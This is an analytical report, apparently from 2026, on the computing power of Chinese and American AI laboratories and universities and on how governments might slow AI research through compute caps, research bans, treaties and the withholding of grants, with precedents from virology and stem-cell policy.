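The Shanghai laboratory's main series is called Intern. Its technical report on InternLM, from June 2023, gives 104 billion parameters and 1.6 trillion training tokens. Intern-S1, from July 2025, is a model for scientific work with images and text. It has 241 billion parameters, of which 28 billion are active. The laboratory trained it on 5 trillion tokens, more than half of them from scientific fields:

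6 × (28 × 10⁹) × (5 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP

The laboratory started with Qwen3, an open-weight language model that Alibaba had already trained on 36 trillion tokens. It then attached its own image-processing model and continued the training.

| Model | Developer | Release | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | Not published | Not published | 2 × 10²⁵ |
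| InternLM | Shanghai AI Laboratory and partners | June 2023 | 104 billion | 1.6 trillion | 1.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Qwen3 (largest) | Alibaba | April 2025 | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | July 2025 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | Not published | Not published | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| Intern-S1 | Shanghai AI Laboratory | July 2025 | 28 billion | 5 trillion, added to Qwen3 | 8.4 × 10²³ |
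| Emu3.5 | BAAI | October 2025 | 34 billion | Over 10 trillion | Over 2 × 10²⁴ |

The GPT-4 figure comes from CSET's estimates and the Grok 4 figure from Epoch AI, and both are uncertain. The other figures are calculated from the developers' numbers and omit reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives scores. The Grok 4 figure includes a lot of reinforcement learning, so the gap looks somewhat wider than it would if all the figures covered the same stages of training.

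InternLM used about a twentieth of GPT-4's compute. Two years later, the laboratory's own training of Intern-S1 used slightly less compute than InternLM had, and about a six-hundredth of Grok 4's. Including Alibaba's earlier training, Intern-S1 took 5.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, still only about a ninetieth of Grok 4's compute. Alibaba did about 85% of that training, so most of the language ability in a leading state laboratory's model came from a company, free of charge.

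Intern-S1-Pro followed in February 2026. It has about a trillion parameters, but only 22 billion are active for each token, so training on each token takes less compute than it did for Intern-S1.

Companies have overtaken the institutes in general-purpose language models. Moonshot AI, a startup, used more than three times as much compute on Kimi K2 as the Shanghai laboratory used on Intern-S1. In 2023, Ding and Xiao could reasonably call BAAI perhaps the most prominent organisation in advanced Chinese AI, but Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu have since become more prominent. The institutes now do more in science, robotics, shared software and testing, where they do not have to outspend companies.

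China's central and local governments are also seeking shares in startups, and DeepSeek is now partly state-owned, according to Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, written for the Asia Society after a large AI conference in Shanghai that July. They add that firms that plan to do business abroad often resist because state ownership can hurt them there.

### Peng Cheng Laboratory

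Peng Cheng Laboratory focuses more on supplying computing power. The governments of Guangdong Province and Shenzhen set it up in 2018, and it too is a new-type institution. It has close ties to Huawei. Its machines helped Huawei train the language model PanGu-α in 2021 and Baidu train ERNIE 3.0 Titan later that year. The lab has since released its own open model, PengCheng Mind, which runs on Huawei's software.

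The PanGu-α training run used 2,048 of Huawei's Ascend 910 chips. Each chip is rated at 256 trillion operations per second, so together they equal roughly 530 to 700 H100s. That is about the size of Vista, the Texas machine that NAIRR users can share. China was running a public AI machine of this size in 2021, three years before the NAIRR pilot began.

Peng Cheng also leads the China Computing Net with Huawei, which is meant to connect AI computing centres and supercomputers across China. Peng Cheng's director, Gao Wen, predicted that users would buy computing power online as they buy electricity, without caring where it came from. By March 2023, more than 30 cities were building or planning AI computing centres. MERICS warns that poor coordination and rivalry between government bodies could waste much of the investment.

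### A shortage of chips

The institutes have much more compute than a university department, but the training figures for Intern-S1 suggest that even the best-supplied institutes are short of it compared with leading companies.

The shortage of computing power began before the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Huawei's team stopped training the largest PanGu-α model after 40 billion tokens, while GPT-3, which had a similar number of parameters, was trained on 300 billion. Alibaba planned to train a language model called PLUG on 128 A100s for 120 days but stopped after 35 days. Ding and Xiao take both cases as evidence that limited compute held back some models' performance. Only three of the 26 projects they studied explicitly reported training without Nvidia chips, so the later export controls affected a supplier that almost all of them used.

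Chinese laboratories have since adapted, but those that use domestic chips lose engineering time modifying their models to run on them. People whom Graylin met at the Shanghai conference described Huawei's AI chips as about two generations behind the world's best. Chinese developers still trained their most advanced models largely on recent Nvidia chips in other countries, which they reached through foreign partners. Huawei is trying to make up for its weaker chips by joining more of them together, and at the conference it showed a system that links 8,192.

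These accounts come from people in an industry that wants the restrictions lifted, so they have a reason to emphasise the damage. But they also admitted finding ways around the problem, which does not help their case. Graylin judges that the controls do real damage but will achieve less as the workarounds become permanent.

Cities try to spread the available computing power. Beijing's city government runs a partnership plan for artificial general intelligence, under which it expects capable companies to share computing power with others. MERICS doubts that competitors will do so willingly.

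### BAAI on the Entity List

The US Commerce Department further restricted BAAI's supplies in March 2025 by adding it to the Entity List, which names organisations that may not receive American goods or technology without a licence. It was one of about 80 additions, more than 50 of them based in China. ABC News reported that a US government committee judged BAAI and another Beijing organisation to have developed large AI models and advanced chips for military purposes. The restrictions can also cover foreign-made products that use American technology, so BAAI cannot avoid them simply by ordering from a third country.

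BAAI said the decision had no factual basis and asked Washington to reverse it. In the fuller statement that Cheng reports, it said that AI, like electricity, is a resource for all humanity, that BAAI's research was public, and that it had taken part in international discussions of AI safety.

BAAI's openness is a weak answer to the American charge, because anyone, including an army, can download an open model, and publishing models does not show what else a laboratory does. The reported American explanation is also a conclusion without published evidence. Outsiders can't tell from this exchange whether BAAI worked for the Chinese military.

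The listing also did not stop BAAI's research. BAAI released Emu3.5 seven months later, although it may have used chips it already owned or started the training before March. The listing may have more effect as those chips age. Even so, the United States can make BAAI's computing more expensive but cannot tell it what to study.

### Chinese university groups

Ordinary university groups in China have much less computing power than these institutes. Ding and Xiao chose large and significant models, so their sample should favour well-equipped teams, but it includes ConSERT, a project of the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and the delivery company Meituan. The team adapted an existing language model in a few minutes on one V100, an older Nvidia chip, work that any American department could afford.

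A team at Renmin University used 128 A100s for a week on a model in the Wu Dao family. That is 32 times as many chips as the typical academic in Khandelwal and colleagues' survey could use. The team's connection with BAAI presumably helped it get access to them. A professor's access to compute in China may depend less on the university than on whether an institute or company wants to work with the professor's group.

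The China Computing Net could help groups without such a partner, but Gao describes it as a service for paying customers, so a researcher would still need a grant large enough to pay for it.

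## How much frontier progress can come from laboratories with little computing power

A professor with a few GPUs cannot train a frontier model, and neither NAIRR nor the China Computing Net is likely to change that. A government that wanted to slow AI might therefore regulate only the companies and the largest institutes, but that could fail if small laboratories supply much of what the large ones build on.

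A laboratory can train a frontier model itself, adapt a model someone else has published, or invent a method that others scale up. Even BAAI is well short of frontier training, since its Emu3.5 run used about a fiftieth of 10²⁶ FLOP.

Many academics adapt published models instead of training their own. Besiroglu and colleagues found that academics without company partners wrote a smaller share of the papers on topics where abstracts mentioned computing power more often. They expect universities to rely increasingly on models that companies train and release.

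Adapting a model can make it much more capable. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), compares OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3. The three predicted text almost equally well after pretraining, the first stage of training, yet they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Large-scale reinforcement learning accounted for much of the difference. A university could apply reinforcement learning to an open model, but only on a small scale. A government could also limit this kind of work without contacting universities, by stopping companies from publishing new weights.

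It has no such shortcut for new methods, which can start with a few people and a few chips.

### University methods in frontier models

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, traced the origins of 36 methods behind two leading open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He classes 29 of them as industry work and seven as academic. Four of the academic methods needed very little compute:

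| Method | Country | What it does | FLOP for the original experiments | Time on four A100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (2015) | UK | Splits rare words into common pieces | 9.0 × 10¹⁸ | 2 hours |
| AdamW (2017) | Germany | Improves how training adjusts the parameters | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 4 hours |
| RMSNorm (2019) | UK | Keeps the numbers inside a model in a steady range | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 31 hours |
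| FlashAttention (2022) | US | Speeds up the comparison of tokens with one another | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 6 days |

The times in the last column are for chips running at full speed. Real experiments might take two or three times as long, which is still only a few weeks for FlashAttention.

FlashAttention came from a team led by Stanford researchers. A language model compares the tokens in a text with one another, and ordinary code stores the whole grid of comparisons in the GPU's main memory. FlashAttention works through the grid in blocks small enough for a faster memory on the chip, without ever storing the whole grid. The result is mathematically the same, but the GPU spends less time moving data. For the original paper, Barnett records hardware equal to about eight A100s. Meta's engineers later drew on the method for the Llama models.

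Barnett covers only pretraining, so his list omits direct preference optimisation, which another Stanford group published in 2023. Developers used to teach a model people's preferences by training a second model to score its answers. The Stanford group found a way to train the model without the second one, directly on pairs of answers, one that people preferred and one they rejected. They tested this on models with up to 6 billion parameters. Meta then used it for Llama 3, whose largest version has 405 billion.

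Some academic methods need more computing power than this. One American academic project on Barnett's list, which developed a way to split very long texts across many chips, used hardware equal to about 400 H100s. Another, on training with high-quality data, used 1.25 × 10²³ FLOP, which would take four A100s more than three years.

Three of the four methods in the table came from Britain and Germany, so an agreement binding only American and Chinese laboratories would not have covered them. All six Chinese methods on the list came from companies. Barnett points out that DeepSeek's developers tend to cite their own colleagues, so the list may undercount contributions from Chinese universities and institutes. Still, nothing in it suggests that Beijing could slow frontier pretraining much by restraining only BAAI or the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

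### A Chinese university project in 2026

A team at Zhejiang University worked at an even smaller scale. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the team's entry in BabyLM, a contest in training language models on very little text. In the smallest English track, entrants may use a collection of 10 million words and show the model up to 100 million words in total, counting repeats. Training a model with 100 million parameters within those limits takes less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, or about a minute on four A100s at full speed. A group could run hundreds of such experiments in a day.

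The team left most of the work to Qiushi Engine, an AI system that read the literature, devised methods, ran experiments and analysed the results. One of its methods hid more of the nearby clues to a missing word, so that the model had to use information from earlier in the text. The final model scored 42.25, the highest on the public leaderboard on 8 September 2026. The best entry from another team scored 41.80.

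That is a small improvement, and it may not carry over to models trained on trillions of words. The contest's limits also don't count the compute Qiushi Engine itself used, which was probably far more than the small models needed. But the project suggests that a university group can now run a long series of experiments on training methods with few chips and much less human labour than before.

### What a cap on experiments would have stopped

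Barnett examined whether limits on compute would also slow the invention of new methods. He traced citations from the papers on Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and three of their predecessors back to the paper that introduced each method. For each of these papers, he added up the compute for all the models it reported training and recorded the rated speed of the hardware. The 2017 Google paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, used one machine with eight P100 GPUs. Its experiments took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or nine hours on four A100s.

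About half of the 36 methods could have been developed under a cap equal to the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 language model. The share is about the same under a limit of eight H100s. Barnett concludes that such caps alone probably would not slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

If a government imposed both caps at once, only 12 to 14 of the 36 methods would fit under them, by the figures in Barnett's table, including five of the seven academic methods. Nine of the 36 needed hardly any operations, because they only rearrange a calculation and a short test is enough to check them, but some of those tests used hardware equal to hundreds of H100s. Even such strict caps would mostly have stopped research at companies and allowed most of the university research to continue.

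The estimates have errors in both directions. Papers rarely report failed experiments, so finding a method took more compute than Barnett's figure. But researchers with less compute would have wasted less of it, or let their chips run for longer. Barnett also counts only the first paper on each method, while the later tests that persuade a company to adopt it can take much more compute. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California that wants governments to restrict research as well as chips, and his result supports that position. However, he published the figures for every method, so anyone can repeat the count.

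Methods that can be developed with little compute may also be getting rarer. The compute used in experiments grew about 2.5-fold a year among methods that needed a significant number of operations, and the hardware used grew about 2.1-fold a year across all methods. If this continues, the median new method in 2028 will need around 1,000 H100s. Chen and colleagues found that the median hardware in language-processing papers grew only about 1.7-fold a year between 2020 and 2025, so typical researchers are falling behind what new methods require.

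### Methods that pay off only at scale

The strongest evidence that small laboratories matter less comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues at MIT (2025). An earlier estimate held that better algorithms had made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and the MIT group looked for the sources of that gain. They removed well-known improvements from a small modern model and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same performance. Together, these improvements accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Untested methods might add another factor of less than ten, which would still leave most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

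Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the rest to methods that help more as training runs grow. The Transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the older LSTM design to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a better one. They estimate that switching to the Transformer and better balancing model size with the amount of training text account for 88% of the gain they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. The exact share is uncertain because they extended trends from small experiments to much larger runs.

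Small laboratories could easily miss a method whose benefit grows with scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers, in which a method saves 10% at 10²⁰ FLOP but makes training four times as efficient at 10²⁵. A university group that tested it at the smaller scale might mistake the gain for noise and drop the idea.

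Experiments on more recent methods also found slow progress at small scale. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined training recipes and public datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025, using at most 10¹⁹ FLOP per run. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency grew by a factor of about 1.9 a year, well below most estimates for large models.

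But researchers don't always need a lot of computing power to discover a method that is useful at large scale. The Transformer's inventors, for example, used only eight GPUs. Gundlach and colleagues could see the Transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM in models with fewer than 30 million parameters, which any university can train.

Small experiments can also give the wrong answer. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then working with OpenAI, published rules for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text. The rules recommended too little text for large models, partly because the team had tested small ones. Google DeepMind corrected the rules in 2022 with experiments that took about 10²³ FLOP by Barnett's estimate. That much compute would take four A100s nearly three years.

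A university can invent an important method but often needs a company to test how important it is. A government that controlled all large training runs could delay that test without stopping the university's research, and the method would remain available to anyone who later escaped the control.

### How much progress comes from algorithms

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the pace of algorithmic progress from the scores of 179 models on 38 tests. They first put all the models on a single scale of capability, then assumed that

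capability = k × log(training FLOP) + b

Here k measures how much a model gains from extra compute, and b covers better algorithms and data. From three families of Llama models, each trained with a single recipe in several sizes, they estimated k at 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

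e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The value of k differed widely across the three Llama families, so its plausible range runs from 1 (no progress) to 50. Ho and colleagues also had to assume that algorithms improve equally fast at every scale, which Gundlach and colleagues dispute.

On the same scale, the best models gained about 0.55 points of capability a year. Algorithms and data would account for 0.3 points of that gain, slightly more than half, and extra training compute for the rest.

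Kaplan goes further and says that algorithmic progress accounts for most of the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. He thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without using more than that in any single run.

Much of the algorithmic progress that Kaplan describes came from companies with compute budgets like Anthropic's, so it can't simply be credited to small laboratories. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Kaplan also calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Developers need huge amounts of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026),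 a Chinese report on his article.

Small laboratories still benefit from efficiency gains once the methods become public. If a frontier model takes 10²⁶ FLOP today and a laboratory can manage 2 × 10²⁴, as BAAI did for Emu3.5, the laboratory needs methods 50 times as efficient to match that model. Those would arrive in a little over two years if efficiency improves sixfold a year, and in about three and a half if it improves threefold. A group with four H100s can do about 5 × 10²² FLOP in a year, so it would need a 2,000-fold improvement. That would take four to seven years at the same rates, and probably much longer if efficiency improves more slowly at small scale.

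This matters a great deal if governments have halted frontier AI development and want to keep it halted, but hardly at all in normal times, because companies would be far ahead by then.

### Proposals to ban some algorithmic research

MIRI has drafted a treaty for such a freeze. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards AI far more capable than humans, possibly for decades. They want the coalition to

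- prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP
- approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP
- allow more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, in one place only at monitored sites
- restrict research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify

The limits on training would stop BAAI from repeating Emu3.5, but would hardly affect a professor with four GPUs. Sixteen H100s, at the useful speed assumed earlier, would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP but could pass 10²² in 18 days. A group could therefore break the lower limit on a cluster that nobody was required to monitor.

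Scher and colleagues want to restrict research because better algorithms would keep making models more capable even if training runs stopped growing. Barnett's figures support them on this point. The experiments behind each of the 36 methods he examined took less than 10²⁴ FLOP in total, and those behind two-thirds of the methods took less than 10²² FLOP. Limits on training runs alone would not have prohibited any of them.

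Better algorithms would also make the agreement harder to enforce. Scher and Thiergart (2025) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors would have to watch more chips as the compute needed for a given capability fell. Eventually they might have to watch the clusters in ordinary university departments.

A government could also try to keep new methods secret. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) discusses classifying AI research as the United States classifies nuclear weapons research, although American courts might object. The paper compares chips to fissile material and algorithms to nuclear science, but acknowledges that physicists had already published the basic science behind the atomic bomb. Secrecy would be similarly limited for AI, because researchers have already published the Transformer and most of the other methods on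 Barnett's list.

Other proposals would not restrict small laboratories. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose limiting the share of compute that AI companies use to make models more capable. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a runaway period in which AI rapidly improves AI, by about a year. They see the cap as a way to gain time for a more lasting arrangement, such as MIRI's.

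Another proposal, Plan A, would make developers publish their algorithmic advances, on the assumption that inspectors would monitor every cluster large enough to exploit them. After Kaplan's disclosure, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that unmonitored clusters might become dangerous much sooner than the plan assumes. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Kaplan's figure covers most Claude models but perhaps not the strongest, and that the danger depends on how much compute the most dangerous capabilities need. Nesov is right that the disclosure does not settle the matter, but it makes publishing every advance look riskier.

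Whether a government needs to restrain university laboratories therefore depends mainly on how long it wants to slow AI. It could probably ignore them for a delay of a year or two, since companies produce most of the methods and only large clusters can take full advantage of those methods. But during a halt of ten years or more, university researchers around the world would have time to publish many new methods, and each one could reduce the number of chips that a secret project needed.

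### Defining and detecting forbidden research

A ban on research needs a definition of what it forbids. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) tried to write one for limits on companies' compute and concluded that the boundaries are too fuzzy for a perfect classification. They would rather count some harmless work as dangerous than miss dangerous work, and they treat activities that use little compute as negligible.

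Both choices cause trouble at a university. Ignoring work that needs little computing power would exempt projects like AdamW and FlashAttention, which are just what MIRI worries about, while treating every doubtful case as dangerous would stop a lot of ordinary science. BabyLM, for example, attracts linguists and cognitive scientists who want to understand how people learn language, and its scoring compares models with children's learning and adults' reading. But a method that teaches a model more from less text could also help a company build a more capable one. FlashAttention is just as hard to classify, because it reduces the computing resources needed for safety experiments as well as for other AI work.

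Officials would then have to find the forbidden work. Chip inspections would not help much, since the same four GPUs could be running a permitted medical imaging project. MIRI's plan relies on interviews and whistleblowers, among other methods. These might work fairly well against a large secret programme that many people know about. A professor and two students are much less likely to report one another, and a system like Qiushi Engine could reduce the number of people who know about a project to one.

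A ban on publication would be easier to enforce, because researchers usually want credit for their discoveries and a published paper is easy to find. It would also remove much of the reward for working on forbidden methods. But officials would have to review papers before publication, since they could not recall a paper once it was published.

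## Stopping research by withholding grants, budgets and computing time

A government would struggle to find small AI projects by inspecting chips, but researchers who want public money describe their plans before they start. An NSF application includes up to 15 pages about the project. The agency therefore learns about work that inspectors would probably miss, and it can stop some of it by declining to fund it.

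| Step | US federal agency | Chinese ministry or city |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the call | Drops or rewrites a programme, though researchers can often propose topics that no call names | Leaves a topic off a list that is often quite specific |
| Rejecting a proposal | Acts on the advice of outside scientists, and now also of a political appointee | Acts on the advice of outside experts, sometimes with a state institute as partner |
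| Adding a condition | Writes it into the terms of the grant | Negotiates targets with the team before signing |
| Ending an award | Cancels it and may have to defend the decision in court | Cancels it, or withholds the next phase of money |
| Denying computing time | Turns down a request for shared machines | Turns down a request, or tells an institute not to share its own cluster |

### Calls and rejections

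American scientists have a lot of influence over which proposals succeed. An NSF programme officer normally sends a proposal to at least three outside reviewers before making a recommendation. An executive order of August 2025 also requires a senior political appointee at each agency to review new funding calls and discretionary grants. The White House could use this review to block an AI topic that the outside reviewers liked.

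An agency can also let a programme lapse. Allen and Taufer mention an NSF scheme for early-career computing researchers, many of them outside the big research universities. Its latest call is now archived and inactive. When a programme lapses this way, researchers have no rejection to appeal. Allen and Taufer also warn that professors who need grants for promotion may choose fundable topics over the ones they consider most important. An agency can therefore redirect research by changing its calls, without rejecting any applications, although this takes years because existing grants continue.

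China's National Natural Science Foundation works similarly: it publishes a guide to topics and has outside experts review proposals. Cities can be more specific. In April 2025 Shanghai's science commission and the Shanghai AI Laboratory invited proposals for basic research on large models. Their notice, *关于发布 2025 年上海市“通用人工智能大模型”基础研究专项指南（第一批）的通知* (上海市科学技术委员会, 2025), lists nine technical topics and offers 500,000 yuan (about $70,000) per one-year project, with at most two projects per topic.

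One topic was the autonomous evolution of models. The commission wanted methods that let a model keep learning, update its knowledge and respond to feedback in a changing environment, or let several models improve together. Such models would adapt after training, which falls far short of designing their own successors. Still, officials worried about losing control of AI might well want to slow this work, and Shanghai was paying people to start it. Another topic was agents that plan long tasks with greater autonomy. Two of the nine topics, tracing the sources of a model's output and detecting AI-generated content, have fairly obvious safety uses.

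The sums are small. At the 2024 price of $30,000 per H100, one award would buy two chips and leave little for anything else. Even if every technical topic got its full number of projects and one follow-up award of a million yuan, the total would be 18 million yuan, about 0.25% of the commission's planned spending for 2026. Teams may have valued the connection with the laboratory more than the money.

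### Conditions and early endings

Each winning team in Shanghai had to agree with the laboratory on the project's outputs, performance targets and tests, or lose the award. Only projects rated excellent could receive the follow-up money, and only one per topic. The city could therefore drop a line of research after a year by rating none of its projects excellent. To stop research under a three-year grant that is already running, an American agency has to wait longer or cancel the grant.

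Conditions on a grant work only if the funder finds out when a researcher breaks them. In 2016 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of American medical research, let the New York non-profit EcoHealth Alliance continue some coronavirus experiments with the Wuhan Institute of Virology. NIH required the researchers to stop and report if a modified virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. In 2021 NIH told Congress that EcoHealth had not promptly reported an unexpected result. EcoHealth replied that it had reported the data in 2018. Either way, NIH had relied on the researchers to report their own results, and the dispute came years after the experiments. An AI agency that funded a project on condition that a model stayed below some level of capability would have the same problem.

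NIH cancelled the EcoHealth grant in April 2020, and the health department's inspector general concluded in 2023 that it had done so improperly. Federal rules let an agency end a grant that no longer serves its goals or priorities, but only as far as the law and the grant's own terms allow. The Chinese foundation's 2007 regulations were narrower. They allowed it to end a project if the lead researcher had left the host institution, could no longer do the work, or had plagiarised or faked results. They did not list a change in priorities, but the foundation would be very unlikely to refuse an order from Beijing on that basis.

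Denying computing time affects fewer people in the United States, where most academics rely on their own university's machines. A Chinese institute such as BAAI may provide a team's money, chips and supervision, so a single refusal can remove all three.

### The pauses on gain-of-function research

The closest American precedent for using grants to restrain dangerous research is from virology. In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories and a long argument over bird flu experiments, the US government stopped new funding for certain gain-of-function studies. The pause covered work that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals. Officials asked researchers already funded for such work to stop voluntarily. Agency heads could exempt projects urgently needed for public health or national security.

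Francis Collins, then director of NIH, said the pause had halted 21 projects. NIH later exempted ten of them, five on influenza and five on MERS. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and sent later proposals of this kind to a review panel at the health department. By 2019 the department had cleared two influenza projects to resume.

For those three years the method worked reasonably well. NIH knew which projects to stop because it was paying for them, and few virologists had another source of money on that scale. But neither the pause nor the review that replaced it applied to work done without federal money. In 2022 researchers at Boston University reported that they had put the spike protein of the Omicron variant onto an early strain of the COVID-19 virus. The combined virus killed 80% of the infected mice, compared with 100% for the early strain. NIH officials asked why they had not heard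 about the experiments beforehand. The university answered that it had no duty to tell NIH because it had paid for the experiments itself, and it denied that they were gain-of-function research.

President Trump ordered a second pause in May 2025. His order covered any infectious agent or toxin, whereas the 2014 pause had covered three groups of viruses. The new order listed seven kinds of outcome that could make an experiment dangerous. It also ended federal support for such work in China, Iran and other countries where the US government considered research poorly supervised. An institution that broke the rules could lose federal life-science grants for up to five years. NIH gave its grantees less than two weeks to search their projects for anything the order might cover. *Nature* reported in July that the agency had suspended dozens of studies, including some on tuberculosis that its own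 staff had not considered dangerous.

The order gave officials 120 days to write a permanent policy, and they missed that deadline in September 2025. Scientists therefore had to stop work under a broad definition without knowing what would be allowed. The order also required officials to plan for research without federal funding and to propose legislation if they lacked the authority to restrict it, which amounts to an admission that withholding grants could not stop that research.

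A similar funding pause for AI would leave much more research unaffected, because companies train nearly all notable AI models and don't need federal grants to train more.

### Stem cells and the money that replaced federal grants

President George W. Bush tried a permanent limit in August 2001. Federal money could pay for research on human embryonic stem cells only if it used cell lines that already existed on the day of his announcement. The White House said there were more than 60 such lines, but only about 21 turned out to be usable. Scientists could still make and study new lines with other money if they kept that work separate from anything the federal government had paid for, so some laboratories bought a second set of equipment.

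Other funders soon paid for the research. Douglas Melton's group at Harvard used private money to create 17 new stem-cell lines and gave them to other scientists in 2004. That November, California voters approved $3 billion in bonds for stem-cell research, and Connecticut, New York and several other states set up smaller funds. President Obama lifted the 2001 limit in March 2009.

*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) estimated the policy's effect by comparing the growth of American research in the field with the growth expected without it. The United States fell 35% to 40% behind the expected level, mostly between 2001 and 2003. It then recovered, largely because of researchers at elite universities and those with partners abroad. The policy therefore delayed American research by two or three years and hurt less wealthy universities most.

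AI researchers could probably replace lost grants faster than stem cell researchers did. Four H100s cost about $120,000, and a group that has them needs little else besides salaries. A wealthy donor could support dozens of such groups for less than California spent on stem cell research in an average year.

### Grant terminations and university freezes in 2025 and 2026

The Trump administration has since used federal research money much more aggressively, for reasons unrelated to AI safety. In 2025 agencies cancelled grants that they associated with diversity programmes, research on misinformation and other topics the administration opposed. In an open letter that June, NIH employees counted 2,100 terminated grants worth about $9.5 billion. NSF cancelled more than 1,500, worth roughly $1 billion. Both amounts are the full value of the awards, part of which researchers had already spent.

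The terminations show how quickly an agency can act against a topic. NSF staff searched the agency's grants for words on a list, and officials could do the same for "reinforcement learning". They would need to check the results carefully, because a listed word can have an unrelated technical meaning. The list that the press published in 2025 included "biases", which many machine-learning papers use as the name for some of a model's parameters.

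The administration also froze money for whole universities, mostly over accusations of antisemitism, admissions policies and campus protests.

| University | Federal money affected in 2025 | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Columbia | $400 million | Settled in July 2025 for $221 million, and most grants resumed |
| Brown | $510 million | Settled in July 2025 and promised $50 million for job training |
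| UCLA | $584 million | A judge ordered the grants restored in August and September 2025 |
| Harvard | $2.2 billion in grants and $60 million in contracts | Won in court in September 2025, and the government appealed that December |
| Cornell | About $1 billion | Settled in November 2025 for $60 million, half of it for agricultural research |
| Northwestern | $790 million | Settled in November 2025 for $75 million |

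Four of the six universities settled, which is strong evidence that research universities can't easily manage without federal money. Harvard, the richest university in the country, set aside $250 million of its own money for a year of research, about a ninth of the multi-year grants it stood to lose.

These freezes were a blunt way to influence research. At UCLA, the suspended money included NSF's support for a mathematics institute that had no part in the dispute. A government that froze a university's grants to stop one AI project would also stop cancer trials, and the AI project might continue if a company's gift was funding it.

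Courts limited both kinds of action. In the Harvard case, Judge Allison Burroughs found that the government had retaliated against protected speech and ignored the procedure Congress requires before an agency withdraws money over discrimination. Individual researchers were less successful. A federal judge in Boston ruled in June 2025 that NIH's terminations were illegal, but the Supreme Court voted 5–4 in August to suspend the part of his ruling that restored about $783 million in grants. The majority thought such claims probably belonged in the Court of Federal Claims, which can award money but generally cannot order an agency to reinstate a grant.

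Withholding resources may be enough to stop a project even if the laboratory later wins in court, because a laboratory that wins compensation two years later has already lost its students and its place in a fast-moving field. A government that only wanted to delay a line of AI research might not care much whether it eventually lost the case, but it would care more if it needed the restriction to last.

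### The NeurIPS dispute of March 2026

A dispute with NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference, gave Chinese scientific bodies an opportunity to use money and academic credit in a similar way in March 2026. A California foundation runs the conference, but Chinese researchers had become central to it. According to The Wire China, China overtook the United States in papers presented there in 2025, and Tsinghua University replaced Google as the largest contributor.

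On 23 March the NeurIPS organisers published a handbook for authors that ruled out submissions from institutions under American sanctions. Accounts of the rule's scope differ. *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* (Tang, 2026) describes it as a ban on organisations on the US Treasury's list of Specially Designated Nationals, which includes about 873 Chinese entities. Baptista reported for Reuters that the conference had already excluded organisations on that list and that the new rule went further.

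The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* supports the second account. The handbook linked to a Treasury search tool that covers more restrictions than the conference has to follow. The wider database included AI companies such as Megvii and CloudWalk, and The Wire China adds that Huawei and SenseTime would also have been excluded. BAAI is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which is a separate matter.

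Researchers in China and elsewhere objected at once. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist in Singapore with no connection to a listed institution, announced that she would not review papers that year. Senior researchers resigned from conference roles, and the China Computer Federation, the field's main professional body, urged its members to disengage from the conference unless the rule changed (Caixin Global, 2026). On 26 March, the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the national federation of scientific societies, accused the conference of bringing politics into scholarship.

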